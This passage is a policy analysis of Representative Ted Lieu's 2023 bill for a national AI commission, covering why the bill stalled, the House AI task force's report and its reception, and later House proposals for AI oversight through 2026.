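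Four cases can't show how often the method works. The fullest evidence comes from *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, in which the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported from the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency in 1981 through 2006. He combined statistical tests with eight detailed case studies. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, according to the reviewers Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*.

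Tama found that commissions lead to reform more often than their reputation suggests. The condition that helps most is a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, and a commission can then offer a proposal people can unite around. Commissions that Congress or the president sets up without a crisis, to promote a policy goal, usually change little. Commissions also do better if the executive branch creates them and if their subject is narrow.

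A pair of commissions from the late 1990s illustrates the difference that the creator can make. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, an executive branch panel prompted important improvements in embassy security. A congressional commission on terrorism, set up after the same attacks, did not lead to reform. The Wilson Quarterly explains that Congress takes much longer to create a commission and appoint its members, by which time the chance for reform may have passed. (The two panels also had different jobs, and embassy security is the narrower one, so the pair can't isolate the effect of who created them.)

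Lieu's commission would have failed all three tests. ChatGPT had caused excitement and alarm, but there had been no disaster or scandal. Congress would have created the commission, and its subject was the regulation of all AI. Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill* describes a commission on AI and the economy that Jay Obernolte proposed in April 2026. Its subject would be narrower, though still wide.

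H.R. 4223 followed Tama's advice on membership fairly closely. In Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, he recommends dividing appointments evenly between the parties, despite the risk of deadlock, because a commission's influence depends on its credibility with both. He found that about two-thirds of commissions reach unanimous conclusions. About half of the most important recommendations from unanimous commissions were adopted, compared with about a third for commissions with dissents. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission failed to reach unanimity. Its six Democratic appointees approved the report and its four Republican appointees dissented, as The Hill recalled.

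The gap between a half and a third may overstate the value of agreement, because mild proposals are probably easier for commissions to agree on and for Congress to adopt. Tama concedes that getting a bland recommendation adopted is no great achievement. Lieu's commission might have reached unanimity by giving up the binding framework that was the reason for creating the commission.

Tama also advises against appointing officeholders, since party loyalty makes compromise harder. Twelve of the eighteen commissioners on President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt were members of Congress, and only eleven commissioners approved its plan. The Solarium Commission is an exception, perhaps because cybersecurity divides the parties less than taxes and spending do. In 2023 it was not yet clear whether AI would divide the parties as much as taxes and spending do, or as little as cybersecurity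 does.

Lieu mainly presented his commission as a way to get knowledge to Congress, but Tama concludes that most commissions owe their influence to political credibility rather than technical expertise. On Tama's account, the commission would have helped more by making it politically safer for a Republican to vote for an AI agency if ten Republican appointees had already recommended one.

The research has limits. Holsti and colleagues note that Tama counted any new law or policy as a success, whether or not it did any good. Amy Zegart examined twelve major reviews of intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 2001 attacks, and found that most reached similar conclusions and that the government did little about them. Tama's sample also includes only commissions that were created and finished their reports, so proposals such as McCaul and Warner's don't count as failures.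 He studied national security, where reforms mostly affect government departments. He expected his theory to apply in other fields, but a regulated industry can lobby against a commission's report in ways an embassy can't.

The record of study commissions is somewhat better if it includes proposals that Congress adopted only after a crisis. In January 2001, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed an agency for homeland security. The report received little attention. After the September attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the proposal into a bill, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. An AI commission could have prepared a similarly useful plan for Congress to adopt after a disaster, but that would do little for people who want an agency to prevent one.

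Congress can also commit itself in advance to deal with a commission's report. The Congressional Research Service describes five rounds of military base closures in which the law gave a commission's list a fast track through Congress, so that members could not quietly protect bases in their own districts. H.R. 4223 included no fast track. Lieu said that Congress could adopt, reject or modify the recommendations, and it could also have ignored them. A fast track would have been hard to justify for this commission, because few members would agree in advance to vote without amendments on a regulatory system that nobody had designed yet, even if they might do so for a list of bases.

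### The committee that already existed

When Lieu introduced H.R. 4223, the government already had a National AI Advisory Committee. Congress had required it in the same 2021 law that defined AI, and the commerce secretary appointed its first members from companies, universities and nonprofits in April 2022. The committee's subjects included research, jobs, international competition, and the oversight of AI through regulation and other means. It published its first annual report in May 2023, a month before Lieu's bill, and encouraged wider use of the NIST framework.

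*Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, noted some apparent overlap between the commissions and task forces proposed that year and existing efforts under two earlier laws. It warned against asking underfunded agencies to repeat work that was underway or complete. It described studying long-term or existential threats as a reasonable purpose for new bodies, but H.R. 4223 did not mention those threats.

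In some respects the existing committee was better designed. It was permanent, so it could have provided the regular review that Buck wanted, and its meetings were open to the public by law. It also needed no new appointments or offices. Congress could have amended its duties to require a plan for regulating AI within a year.

Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, nevertheless endorsed Lieu's bill as head of the nonprofit EqualAI. She praised the range of perspectives the new commission would include. Her own committee had a range of perspectives too, but a member of President Biden's cabinet had chosen everyone on it, after considering suggestions from Congress and others. Its main job was to advise the president and a White House office. It could discuss regulation, whereas Lieu's commission would have had to propose a binding framework by a deadline.

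The new commission would therefore have added little expertise, but it would have added ten members chosen by Republicans and a report that congressional leaders of both parties had helped produce. If Tama is right about where commissions get their influence, the members and the report were worth having, provided the leaders wanted a report. In June 2023, Mintz saw no indication that the House leadership supported the bill.

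## Why did the bill never get a vote?

House leaders never publicly showed any interest in H.R. 4223, and the Science Committee never took it up. Nobody is on record as blocking it. Most likely, the Republicans who controlled the schedule saw no need for it. They could educate members about AI without passing a law, and the bill required a final report proposing the kind of regulation most of them did not want. This is partly inference, because neither committee chair Frank Lucas nor either Speaker of the 118th Congress seems to have explained why the bill got no hearing. Lieu has complained in *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) that House Republican leaders passed no law with AI guardrails, but he was talking about a later Congress.

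### The legislative record

The House took no recorded action on the bill after referring it to the committee on 20 June 2023. Its ten cosponsors were five Republicans (Buck, Robert Wittman of Virginia, Zachary Nunn of Iowa, Marcus Molinaro of New York and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania) and five Democrats (Eshoo, Christopher Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, Abigail Spanberger of Virginia and Pramila Jayapal of Washington). They ranged from Jayapal, the leader of the House's progressive caucus, to Fitzpatrick, one of the most moderate House Republicans. But including Lieu, the bill had the support of only eleven of the House's 435 members, and a petition to force a bill out of committee against the chair's wishes needs 218 signatures.

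Brian Schatz appears never to have filed the promised companion bill in the Senate, as there is no trace of one. On 20 June 2023, the day Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 4223, Lieu's office said Schatz "will be introducing" a companion, and five weeks later Lieu told the House that Schatz would carry the proposal. On 20 June 2024, Schatz and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a different AI bill, which would have had the Commerce Department run a public education campaign. That bill took up an idea from a Senate working group on AI, according to Nextgov's *Bill would require Commerce to launch AI public awareness campaign* (2024).

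With a Senate companion bill, the Democratic-controlled Senate could have passed its own version of the commission proposal and sent it to the House, though the companion could not have made Lucas schedule a markup.

No one appears to have reintroduced the commission bill after January 2025 either. Four of its eleven sponsors had left the House by then: Buck had resigned, Eshoo and Spanberger had not run again, and Molinaro had lost his seat. Lieu turned to other projects. In April 2026 he and Jay Obernolte proposed a package of more than 20 measures based on the task force's recommendations, according to his office's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. He also co-chairs an AI commission announced by Hakeem Jeffries, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, but its members are House Democrats and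 Jeffries needed no law to create it.

The general idea still had support in October 2026, when Zoë Baird, a lawyer and former head of the Markle Foundation, asked Congress to "quickly establish" a bipartisan commission on AI. Her article *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. Unlike Lieu in 2023, she wants Congress to take some steps immediately, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies.

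### How unusual was this?

Most House bills never leave committee. Of the 10,556 introduced in the 118th Congress, committees reported 831, or about 8 percent, and the House passed 660, or about 6 percent. (These totals combine the 2023 figures from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) with the 2024 figures from its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026).) So the failure of H.R. 4223 is not evidence that anyone in particular opposed it.

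The average doesn't explain much, however. Members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting a vote, but Lieu had found a Republican partner and ten endorsers, and he asked the Speaker for a vote. According to Mintz's analysis, the drafters had also tried to give the White House, party leaders and existing agencies a stake in the bill.

Mintz did not mention committee chairs, and the bill gave them no commission appointments or seats. That included Lucas, who had the first decision on whether the bill would advance. A Senate proposal from Mark Warner and Mike Rounds for a commission on AI and the workforce would give legislators a larger role. FedScoop reported that ten members of Congress would sit on that commission and help choose its other members.

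Fewer bills became law in the 118th Congress than in any Congress since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which also described standoffs at every budget deadline and infighting among House Republicans. This must have hurt marginal bills, but House committees still reported hundreds of bills, including several on AI.

Committees reported 831 bills, 557 of them (two-thirds) in 2024. A bill that had not moved by the end of 2023 could therefore still have had a real chance of being reported, and lost it because of something that happened in early 2024. The table compares the bill's age with the events that people might blame.

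| Event | Date | Age of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker Kevin McCarthy brings in AI experts to brief members | 25 April 2023 | 8 weeks before introduction |
| Senator Chuck Schumer announces expert forums on AI | 21 June 2023 | 1 day |
| The House removes McCarthy | 3 October 2023 | 15 weeks |
| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 4 months |
| House leaders announce the AI task force | 20 February 2024 | 8 months |
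| Buck's resignation takes effect | 22 March 2024 | 9 months |
| House Republicans meet to discuss their approach to AI | June 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| The Science Committee approves nine other AI bills | 11 September 2024 | Almost 15 months |

### McCarthy's briefings

McCarthy had settled on sessions with experts as a way to study AI before Lieu introduced the bill. In April 2023 he invited two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, to speak to members of both parties. He had earlier taken a group of members to MIT and asked the university to create a course for the Intelligence Committee, and he had talked to Sam Altman about a similar session. He told Fox News that members should learn about AI "before we're doing any legislation" and that he planned more sessions on other topics.

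Lieu and McCarthy were making nearly the same argument, but the briefings already gave McCarthy what he said he wanted, on terms that suited a Republican Speaker. He could choose who gave them, Democrats appointed nobody, and no final report had to recommend a binding framework. He therefore had little reason to spend committee or floor time on a commission. This is an inference from what he said in April, as he does not seem to have commented on the bill itself.

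On 27 July, Lieu asked for a vote in a five-minute speech on the House floor. The Congressional Record printed it under the title *Bidenomics* (2023) because he began by praising the economy under President Biden and accusing Republicans of wanting to jail women for concealing abortions. He then urged the Speaker to bring up the commission bill and the bill on AI and nuclear launch, but neither got a vote. Criticizing Republicans seemed an odd way to seek a Republican Speaker's help, although members usually give such speeches for the public and negotiate over the schedule in private.

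The nuclear bill never got a vote either, even though it created no agency and put no duty on any company. That makes it harder to explain the outcome by hostility to regulation. Low priority probably accounts for a good part of what happened to both bills.

### Schumer's forums

Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, announced his own plan for AI the day after Lieu introduced the bill. He called it the SAFE Innovation framework. He planned to hold "AI Insight Forums" with experts, starting later in 2023, and use what they said to produce bipartisan legislation.

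Mintz's lawyers immediately warned that a senior member of Lieu's own party might frustrate the bill. Lieu's commission and Schumer's plan were both ways to hear from experts before legislating, but Schumer's didn't need a vote, money or the president's signature. At Georgetown on 22 June, an audience member asked Lieu what Schumer's announcement meant for his commission. Lieu replied that Schumer "didn't actually introduce any legislation" and that bringing experts together to help write a law "sounds like a commission to me."

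Lieu may have meant this as a sign that Schumer agreed with him, but if the forums were a commission, senators already had one. Schatz would have been asking Schumer, his party's leader, for floor time to set up a second study of a subject Schumer was about to study himself. The absence of a companion bill fits this account, as does Schatz's decision a year later to take an idea from Schumer's working group. But Schatz has given no public reason for not introducing a companion bill, so the connection remains a guess.

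The forums are a much weaker explanation for the House's inaction, since Schumer had no power over Lucas or McCarthy. They might even have helped the bill. McCarthy had dismissed Schumer's earlier AI proposals as "political" and joked that a man with a flip phone shouldn't be talking about the subject. If McCarthy wanted an alternative, a commission that began in the House, with Republicans choosing half of its members, could have appealed to him.

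### The fall of 2023

The House removed McCarthy as Speaker on 3 October, the first time it had ever removed a Speaker. Buck was one of the eight Republicans who voted against him. The House could do almost no other business until it elected Mike Johnson on 25 October, after four rounds according to Howerter's *2023 congressional recap* (2024).

The three weeks the House spent without a Speaker are a weak explanation for the bill's failure, because it had already waited fifteen weeks under McCarthy and had another fourteen months under Johnson. Buck's vote to remove McCarthy probably made him unpopular with McCarthy's allies, but nothing suggests that anyone punished the bill for it. Johnson was also no more receptive than McCarthy. In May 2024 he said he opposed overregulating AI companies because it would stifle innovation and competition.

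Biden signed his executive order five days after Johnson's election. The order directed existing agencies to write standards and guidance on AI, and it used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Some Democrats may have felt less need for a commission once agencies had this work to do. But a supporter of the bill could reasonably have treated the order as a reason to press harder for legislation, because an executive order cannot give an agency new legal powers and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, seventeen days after the commission bill expired.

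Republican members who worked on AI opposed Biden's executive order at a meeting in June 2024, according to Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024). The order may have made them more suspicious of federal oversight in general. No one has publicly linked it to H.R. 4223, and the bill had been in committee for four months when Biden signed the order.

### The task force and the departures

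The task force created in February 2024 is a more likely reason the bill got no vote in its second year. Once it existed, Lucas could have answered any request for a markup by pointing out that members of both parties, with Lieu as co-chair, were already doing the work. The task force cannot explain the bill's first eight months, and it was partly a response to the stalemate.

Lieu did not at first treat the commission and the panel as alternatives. His office was still promoting the commission in a handout updated in February 2024 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2024). But becoming co-chair of the panel let him put his ideas directly to its Republican members, and pressing for a rival study would have been awkward.

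The bill lost its main Republican advocate when Buck resigned a month later, but it had already gone nine months without a hearing while he was in the House. Four other Republicans remained as cosponsors, and any of them could have taken over his role. Eshoo stayed until the Congress ended, so her retirement could only have affected a reintroduction.

A bill can advance after its sponsor leaves, as another of Eshoo's bills did. In July 2023, she introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. Obernolte took it over after she left, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement*, and the House Science Committee approved the new version 29 to 0 in June 2026. The commission bill was in some ways better placed, because its main sponsor, Lieu, never left.

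### Nine other AI bills

The commission bill, H.R. 4223, was not among the nine AI bills that the Science Committee approved in one day in September 2024. That markup is the most useful evidence about why the bill failed. Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2024) lists the nine, which covered AI for small businesses, education, training for workers, and standards for companies that make synthetic DNA, among other subjects. They included Eshoo's CREATE AI Act and another bill that Obernolte and Lieu had led, as Hendrix reported in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024).

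So Lucas's committee had time for AI and was willing to approve a bill by a Democrat and to work with Lieu. H.R. 4223 differed from the nine bills in its purpose. They supported research, training and standards, while its commission had to propose binding rules for the industry. In the House Science Committee Republicans' *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Lucas said the markup would help keep America ahead "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations".

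That remark was about the bills he had just passed, and it came more than a year after Lieu's bill reached him. The task force was also due to report by the end of the year, and even a chairman with no objection to regulation might have declined to order a second study three months before the first one arrived. His concern about regulation and the pending report probably both mattered, but the concern about regulation fits better with the bill's first eight months, when there was no task force to wait for.

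Including the commission bill in the September markup would probably not have saved it. Lofgren later said that the CREATE AI Act had been "ready for the finish line" in that Congress, but that act did not become law. The commission bill would have needed to leave committee much earlier, and it would still have needed help from Republican leaders to reach the floor.

### Why nobody drafted the agency

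Unlike the commission proposal, Lieu's proposal for an agency never became a bill that a House committee could consider. He planned to base the bill on the commission's report, but Congress never created the commission.

Lieu could have written an agency bill without waiting for a commission's report. In June 2024, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were preparing a bill to require licenses for AI without one. Holding back was a reasonable way for Lieu to avoid losing an early vote, but it also let opponents block an agency without voting against it, by leaving the commission bill in committee.

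Republican opposition to an agency is much better documented than opposition to the commission. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who ran the House schedule, met Republican committee chairs and members working on AI in June 2024. A person in the room told Axios that House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies, required licenses, spent money on research or put burdens on new developers. The list did not include a study commission. This anonymous account deserves some caution, but Scalise told Fox News on the record that "we shouldn't be having some new regulatory structure" and that new rules would "solve a problem that doesn't exist". Obernolte confirmed that Scalise had made his position clear on "spinning up new federal agencies".

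Their main argument was about competition. Scalise feared that heavy regulation would let China catch up. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the software company Palantir who supported Trump's campaign, told Axios that having to ask the government for permission would inevitably slow developers down. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican on the task force, wanted Congress to review, sector by sector, what existing law already covered. Adam Thierer had put these views to Lieu at Brookings nine months earlier, and Scalise, the House majority leader, now held similar ones.

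Lieu said he was surprised at "how unfamiliar" Scalise was with the task force, whose members in both parties agreed on encouraging innovation while reducing harm. That agreement did not extend to creating a new regulator. Even Todd Young, a Republican in Schumer's working group and Schatz's partner on the education bill, told Axios that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency". The meeting came too late to explain why Lieu had not drafted a bill to create an agency, but it supported his January 2023 prediction that Congress would reject one.

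## Did the House task force do the commission's work?

The House task force on AI did part of the commission's work. Its members heard from experts, agreed across party lines on a general approach, and recommended leaving most oversight to existing regulators. They did not propose the binding framework that H.R. 4223 would have required, and they left open whether the most powerful general-purpose models need their own overseer. Lieu has since worked on the unfinished questions through a bill with Jay Obernolte, the task force's chair, and a commission made up only of House Democrats.

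### Twenty-four members and ten months

The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced in February that the task force would study how the United States could stay ahead in AI "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". Obernolte promised a report on "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. This assignment sounded close to the commission's, but the two bodies differed in almost every other way.

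| | Commission in H.R. 4223 | House task force |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 people with relevant backgrounds, ten chosen by each party | 24 sitting House members, twelve chosen by each party's leader |
| Legal basis | A law | A decision by the Speaker and the Democratic leader |
| Powers | Could require information from federal bodies, but not from companies | None of its own |
| Deadline | Final report one year after the last appointment | None announced |
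| Duty to recommend a structure of government | Yes, along with a binding framework | No |
| Follow-up | Another report a year later | None required |

Only two of the eleven members who had sponsored H.R. 4223, Lieu and Anna Eshoo, served on the task force. None of the bill's five Republican cosponsors did, so no Republican on the task force had publicly backed a commission that would propose binding rules. The leaders may not have intended this, since they were looking for members of the committees that deal with AI, but it made a proposal for a new regulator even less likely.

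Lieu and Obernolte later said the task force's members came from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society. One of those experts, Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, thought the range of people consulted had made the report better.

People like Wiley could have written and voted on the report as members of Lieu's commission, but they only advised the task force, and politicians decided what to do with their advice. The task force also had no legal duty to hold its discussions in public, so it did little for the openness Lieu had wanted.

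The report came out reasonably quickly, on 17 December 2024, ten months after the task force was announced. But the 118th Congress had only 17 days left, so any legislation based on the report would have to wait for the next Congress.

### What the task force recommended

The task force's report has more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Its subjects include national security, energy, civil rights, health, agriculture and intellectual property. Iyer and Hendrix also collected comments from fifteen experts and advocates, who disagreed about the report's quality but mostly agreed about what kind of report it was.

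The task force chose to rely on sector regulators rather than a new AI agency. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, praised it for taking this approach and giving those regulators the tools and expertise to deal with AI in their fields. Lieu had wanted something similar in 2023 for cars, trains and planes, asking for more regulators who understood AI. The approach did not help much with a product like ChatGPT, which belongs to no single field.

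The task force also recommended moving in small steps. Lieu explained in the announcement from Hakeem Jeffries's office that AI hardware and software were changing quickly and that "we don't know what we don't know." Eighteen months earlier, he had given much the same reason for wanting a commission. More study had not removed the uncertainty and probably never could, because the technology kept changing in the meantime.

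The report did leave room for new rules. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety requirements, quoted a passage on risks that are new because AI has new abilities. He also quoted the members as writing that when an AI issue is recent, "we need to more thoroughly consider" how well existing regulation addresses it. The commission would have had to assess this itself, at least for powerful general-purpose systems.

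Catastrophic risk seems to have had little influence on the recommendations. Neil Chilson, who had argued against an AI agency in 2023, was pleased that the task force rejected "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and put demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Chilson wanted this outcome and described it favorably, but Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also noticed the emphasis on "demonstrable" harms, and he approved of it because discrimination and surveillance were already hurting people. None of the fifteen commenters discussed losing control of AI. Only Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS used the term "x-risk" (existential risk), and she said the real x-risk was the lack of data privacy.

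Whether a focus on demonstrable harm can deal with a danger like an engineered virus depends on what counts as a demonstration. Congress could act before anyone gets hurt if a laboratory test showing that a model gives dangerous help is enough, but not if the standard requires an actual attack.

This makes the report's recommendations on testing more important than they look. Green-Lowe welcomed the report's support for more investment in standards, evaluations and research. Chilson liked the same part because industry would lead the testing. He also thought many current evaluations relied more on "vibes" than on results anyone could verify. If he is right, a demonstrable-harm standard would be hard to apply in advance until the tests improved, and companies with products to sell would have a large role in improving them.

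In 2023, Lieu was undecided about very large models that anyone can download. The task force leaned toward allowing them. Alondra Nelson, of the Center for American Progress and the Institute for Advanced Study, noted that the task force treated open models as a possible source of innovation and wanted evidence to guide any assessment of their risks. That is a sensible way to study the question, but it leaves open what Congress should do if the evidence shows that a model is dangerous after users have downloaded copies, which they can keep even if the developer withdraws it.

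The report was vaguest on preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Castro thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. Venzke concluded from it that Congress should avoid blocking state legislation. Adam Thierer, Chilson's co-author in 2023, complained that the task force "completely punts" on the issue. Thierer was probably right, since two careful readers used the same chapter to support opposite policies.

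### Who was satisfied?

Opponents of a new agency had the most reason to be happy. Thierer still complained about state laws, but he found "much to like" in the report's flexible, incremental approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach".

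H.R. 4223 had also called for a risk-based approach, but a binding one. A business group could welcome the task force's version because it imposed no obligations.

In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) thought the task force had fulfilled its purpose of setting out the regulatory standards and congressional action needed. People who wanted stronger rules were less impressed. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said the report was "gesturing towards" many harms but offered few meaningful policies to address them, and that it heavily favored adopting AI, even in sectors where the benefits were unproven.

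Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, made the most specific objection. She called the report's approach "ex-post", meaning it would mostly deal with harm after it happened. She wanted companies to meet basic transparency and safety requirements early in development, and compared waiting to the decision twenty years earlier to leave social media largely alone. Wiley praised the task force's consultations but also saw gaps. She wanted regular testing and a ban on biased AI.

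The task force's report gave competition less attention than Buck would have liked. Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, was surprised to find antitrust in an appendix, as a subject for future exploration. Buck was never on the task force and had left Congress before the report came out.

None of the fifteen commenters asked for a new AI agency. The closest was Venzke, who supported building "governmental infrastructure" to monitor and assess AI harms, an idea he credited to a Commerce Department office. I wouldn't read too much into this, because Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and an advocate with only a few paragraphs had good reason to leave out a proposal with almost no chance. Still, an idea that had been near the center of the debate in May 2023 was missing from the first reactions to the House's main study of AI.

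### From recommendations to a bill

Lieu said at an Axios event in February 2025 that the task force's members had "all signed onto" the report and that he hoped to put some of its recommendations into effect during that Congress. He also wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. He said that if lawmakers funded the institute and told it what to do, the executive branch would have to carry out their instructions. But the money was part of a larger budget fight with a March deadline.

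He and Obernolte introduced their main attempt at legislation on 27 April 2026, sixteen months after the report. The American Leadership in AI Act, or H.R. 8516, combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many of which other members had introduced separately. The summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu groups them under five aims:

- Better ways to measure and test AI, including voluntary standards and best practices from NIST.
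- Shared research resources for universities, companies and government.
- Updated rules for how federal agencies buy, use and secure AI.
- Education, job training and research on how AI affects employment.
- Stronger penalties for AI-enabled fraud and impersonation, remedies for victims of deepfakes, and support for whistleblowers.

The last group comes closest to regulation, and most of it concerns people who misuse AI. GovInfo's official record, *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), shows that the text refers to existing laws on mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. Raising the penalty for an existing crime when someone commits it with AI is much easier than deciding what a developer must do before releasing a model. The whistleblower protection provision could give the government the most information about the leading companies, because their employees may know about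 dangers that outsiders cannot see.

The summary doesn't mention a new regulator, licenses, engineered viruses or loss of control. Lieu was pursuing other AI bills by then, so the package doesn't represent everything he wanted. It was limited to proposals that already had support in both parties, and the parts of the 2023 agenda that could meet that condition were mainly those on research, standards, training and fraud.

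H.R. 8516 has not got far either. As of early September, LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists five sponsors, four Democrats and Obernolte, and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. H.R. 4223 went to only one committee, but the Speaker sent H.R. 8516 to seven, each to consider the provisions in its own field: Science, Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means.

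The size of the package may matter less than this suggests, because its parts can advance separately. LegiScan's list of related bills includes one that had passed the House and reached the Senate by February 2026. Committees approved two more that summer, including the act on shared research computing that Eshoo first introduced. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

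### The Democrats' own commission

House leaders did not renew the task force when the new Congress began in January 2025. Jeffries said Republicans had "abandoned" it, and on 9 December 2025 he announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina are the co-chairs, and two senior committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, serve alongside them. In its release, Lofgren's office promised important roles for Democrats who had served on the task force and invited every other House Democrat to take part.

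This commission's name makes it easy to confuse with the 2023 proposal. Its members include no outside experts or Republicans, and it has no basis in law. It is a one-party task force by the definitions that apply to the earlier bodies, and its job is to develop expertise and a policy for House Democrats.

Jeffries planned the first meeting of the House Democrats' AI commission for early January 2026, with the midterm elections in mind, according to Office of Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026). In May the co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting researchers, students, educators and labor experts, among others, according to Office of Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026). Lieu said in June that the co-chairs would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of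 the year, for use "when Democrats are in control", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He added that the commission spoke for itself, not for the party's leaders.

The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, objected to the people in charge. Its *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) complained that Lieu had cautioned against regulating AI quickly and had repeated industry arguments about innovation, and noted that Gottheimer used to work for Microsoft. The complaint about Lieu's caution fits his 2023 statements better than his more recent ones.

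*Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that the commission's five leaders had received unusually large financial support from AI executives, investors and super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Goldstein thought the spending seemed intended to shape the party's policy. That suspicion about the donors' motives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted. In June the commission rejected a bipartisan draft that labor and civil liberties groups also opposed. The commission's framework will be better evidence, but it doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026.

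When Jeffries announced the commission, a one-party framework looked like a poor substitute for a bipartisan report. The framework's prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. They take over in January 2027 and are preparing many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They will choose the committee chairs and schedule the votes, which Lieu could not do in 2023. To turn a framework into law, they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

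### The unfinished tasks

The task force met one of Lieu's goals, agreement across the parties, fairly well. He said all its members signed the report, and they ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive New York Democrat, to conservatives such as Michael Cloud of Texas and Eric Burlison of Missouri. If Jordan Tama is right, such agreement also gives a commission most of its influence.

The review of existing agencies is only partly done. The task force examined AI field by field and recommended stronger regulators, which is useful but narrower than the agency-by-agency review in H.R. 4223. In October 2026, Baird proposed a new commission. Her first question for it was what role the federal government should have and what capabilities it already had or urgently needed. The commission would have six months to produce its initial report and would combine committee leaders with outside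 experts, which neither H.R. 4223 nor the task force required.

The task force partly answered the question of what government structure should oversee AI. For AI in medicine, banking or farming, it favored the regulators that already cover those fields. For powerful general-purpose models, the House still has no bipartisan study of the kind the bill asked for, which would compare possible forms of oversight and judge whether they would work. Individual members have instead introduced competing bills.

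Nobody has finished the binding framework. The task force did not write one, the Lieu-Obernolte package relies on voluntary standards for developers, and the Democrats' version is still to come. The 2023 commission might well have done no better, since its members could have deadlocked or signed something as general as the task force's report. But the bill would have required them to try, and if they had failed to agree, Congress would have learned which parts of a framework the two sides could not accept.

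## Where would later House bills put the oversight of AI?

In 2026, House members proposed putting AI oversight in three different departments. One proposal would give it to the Commerce Department, working with licensed outside auditors. Another would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down an AI system after something goes wrong. The third would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve systems before their release. This new department comes closest to the agency Ted Lieu called for in January 2023, but Lieu sponsors the Homeland Security bill.

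The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put oversight in the Commerce Department, and Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) reached the House on 23 July 2026. Two months later, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled the bill for a new department, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Casar–Sanders bill |
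|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department, advised by licensed auditors | Department of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for bigger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Developers of advanced AI |
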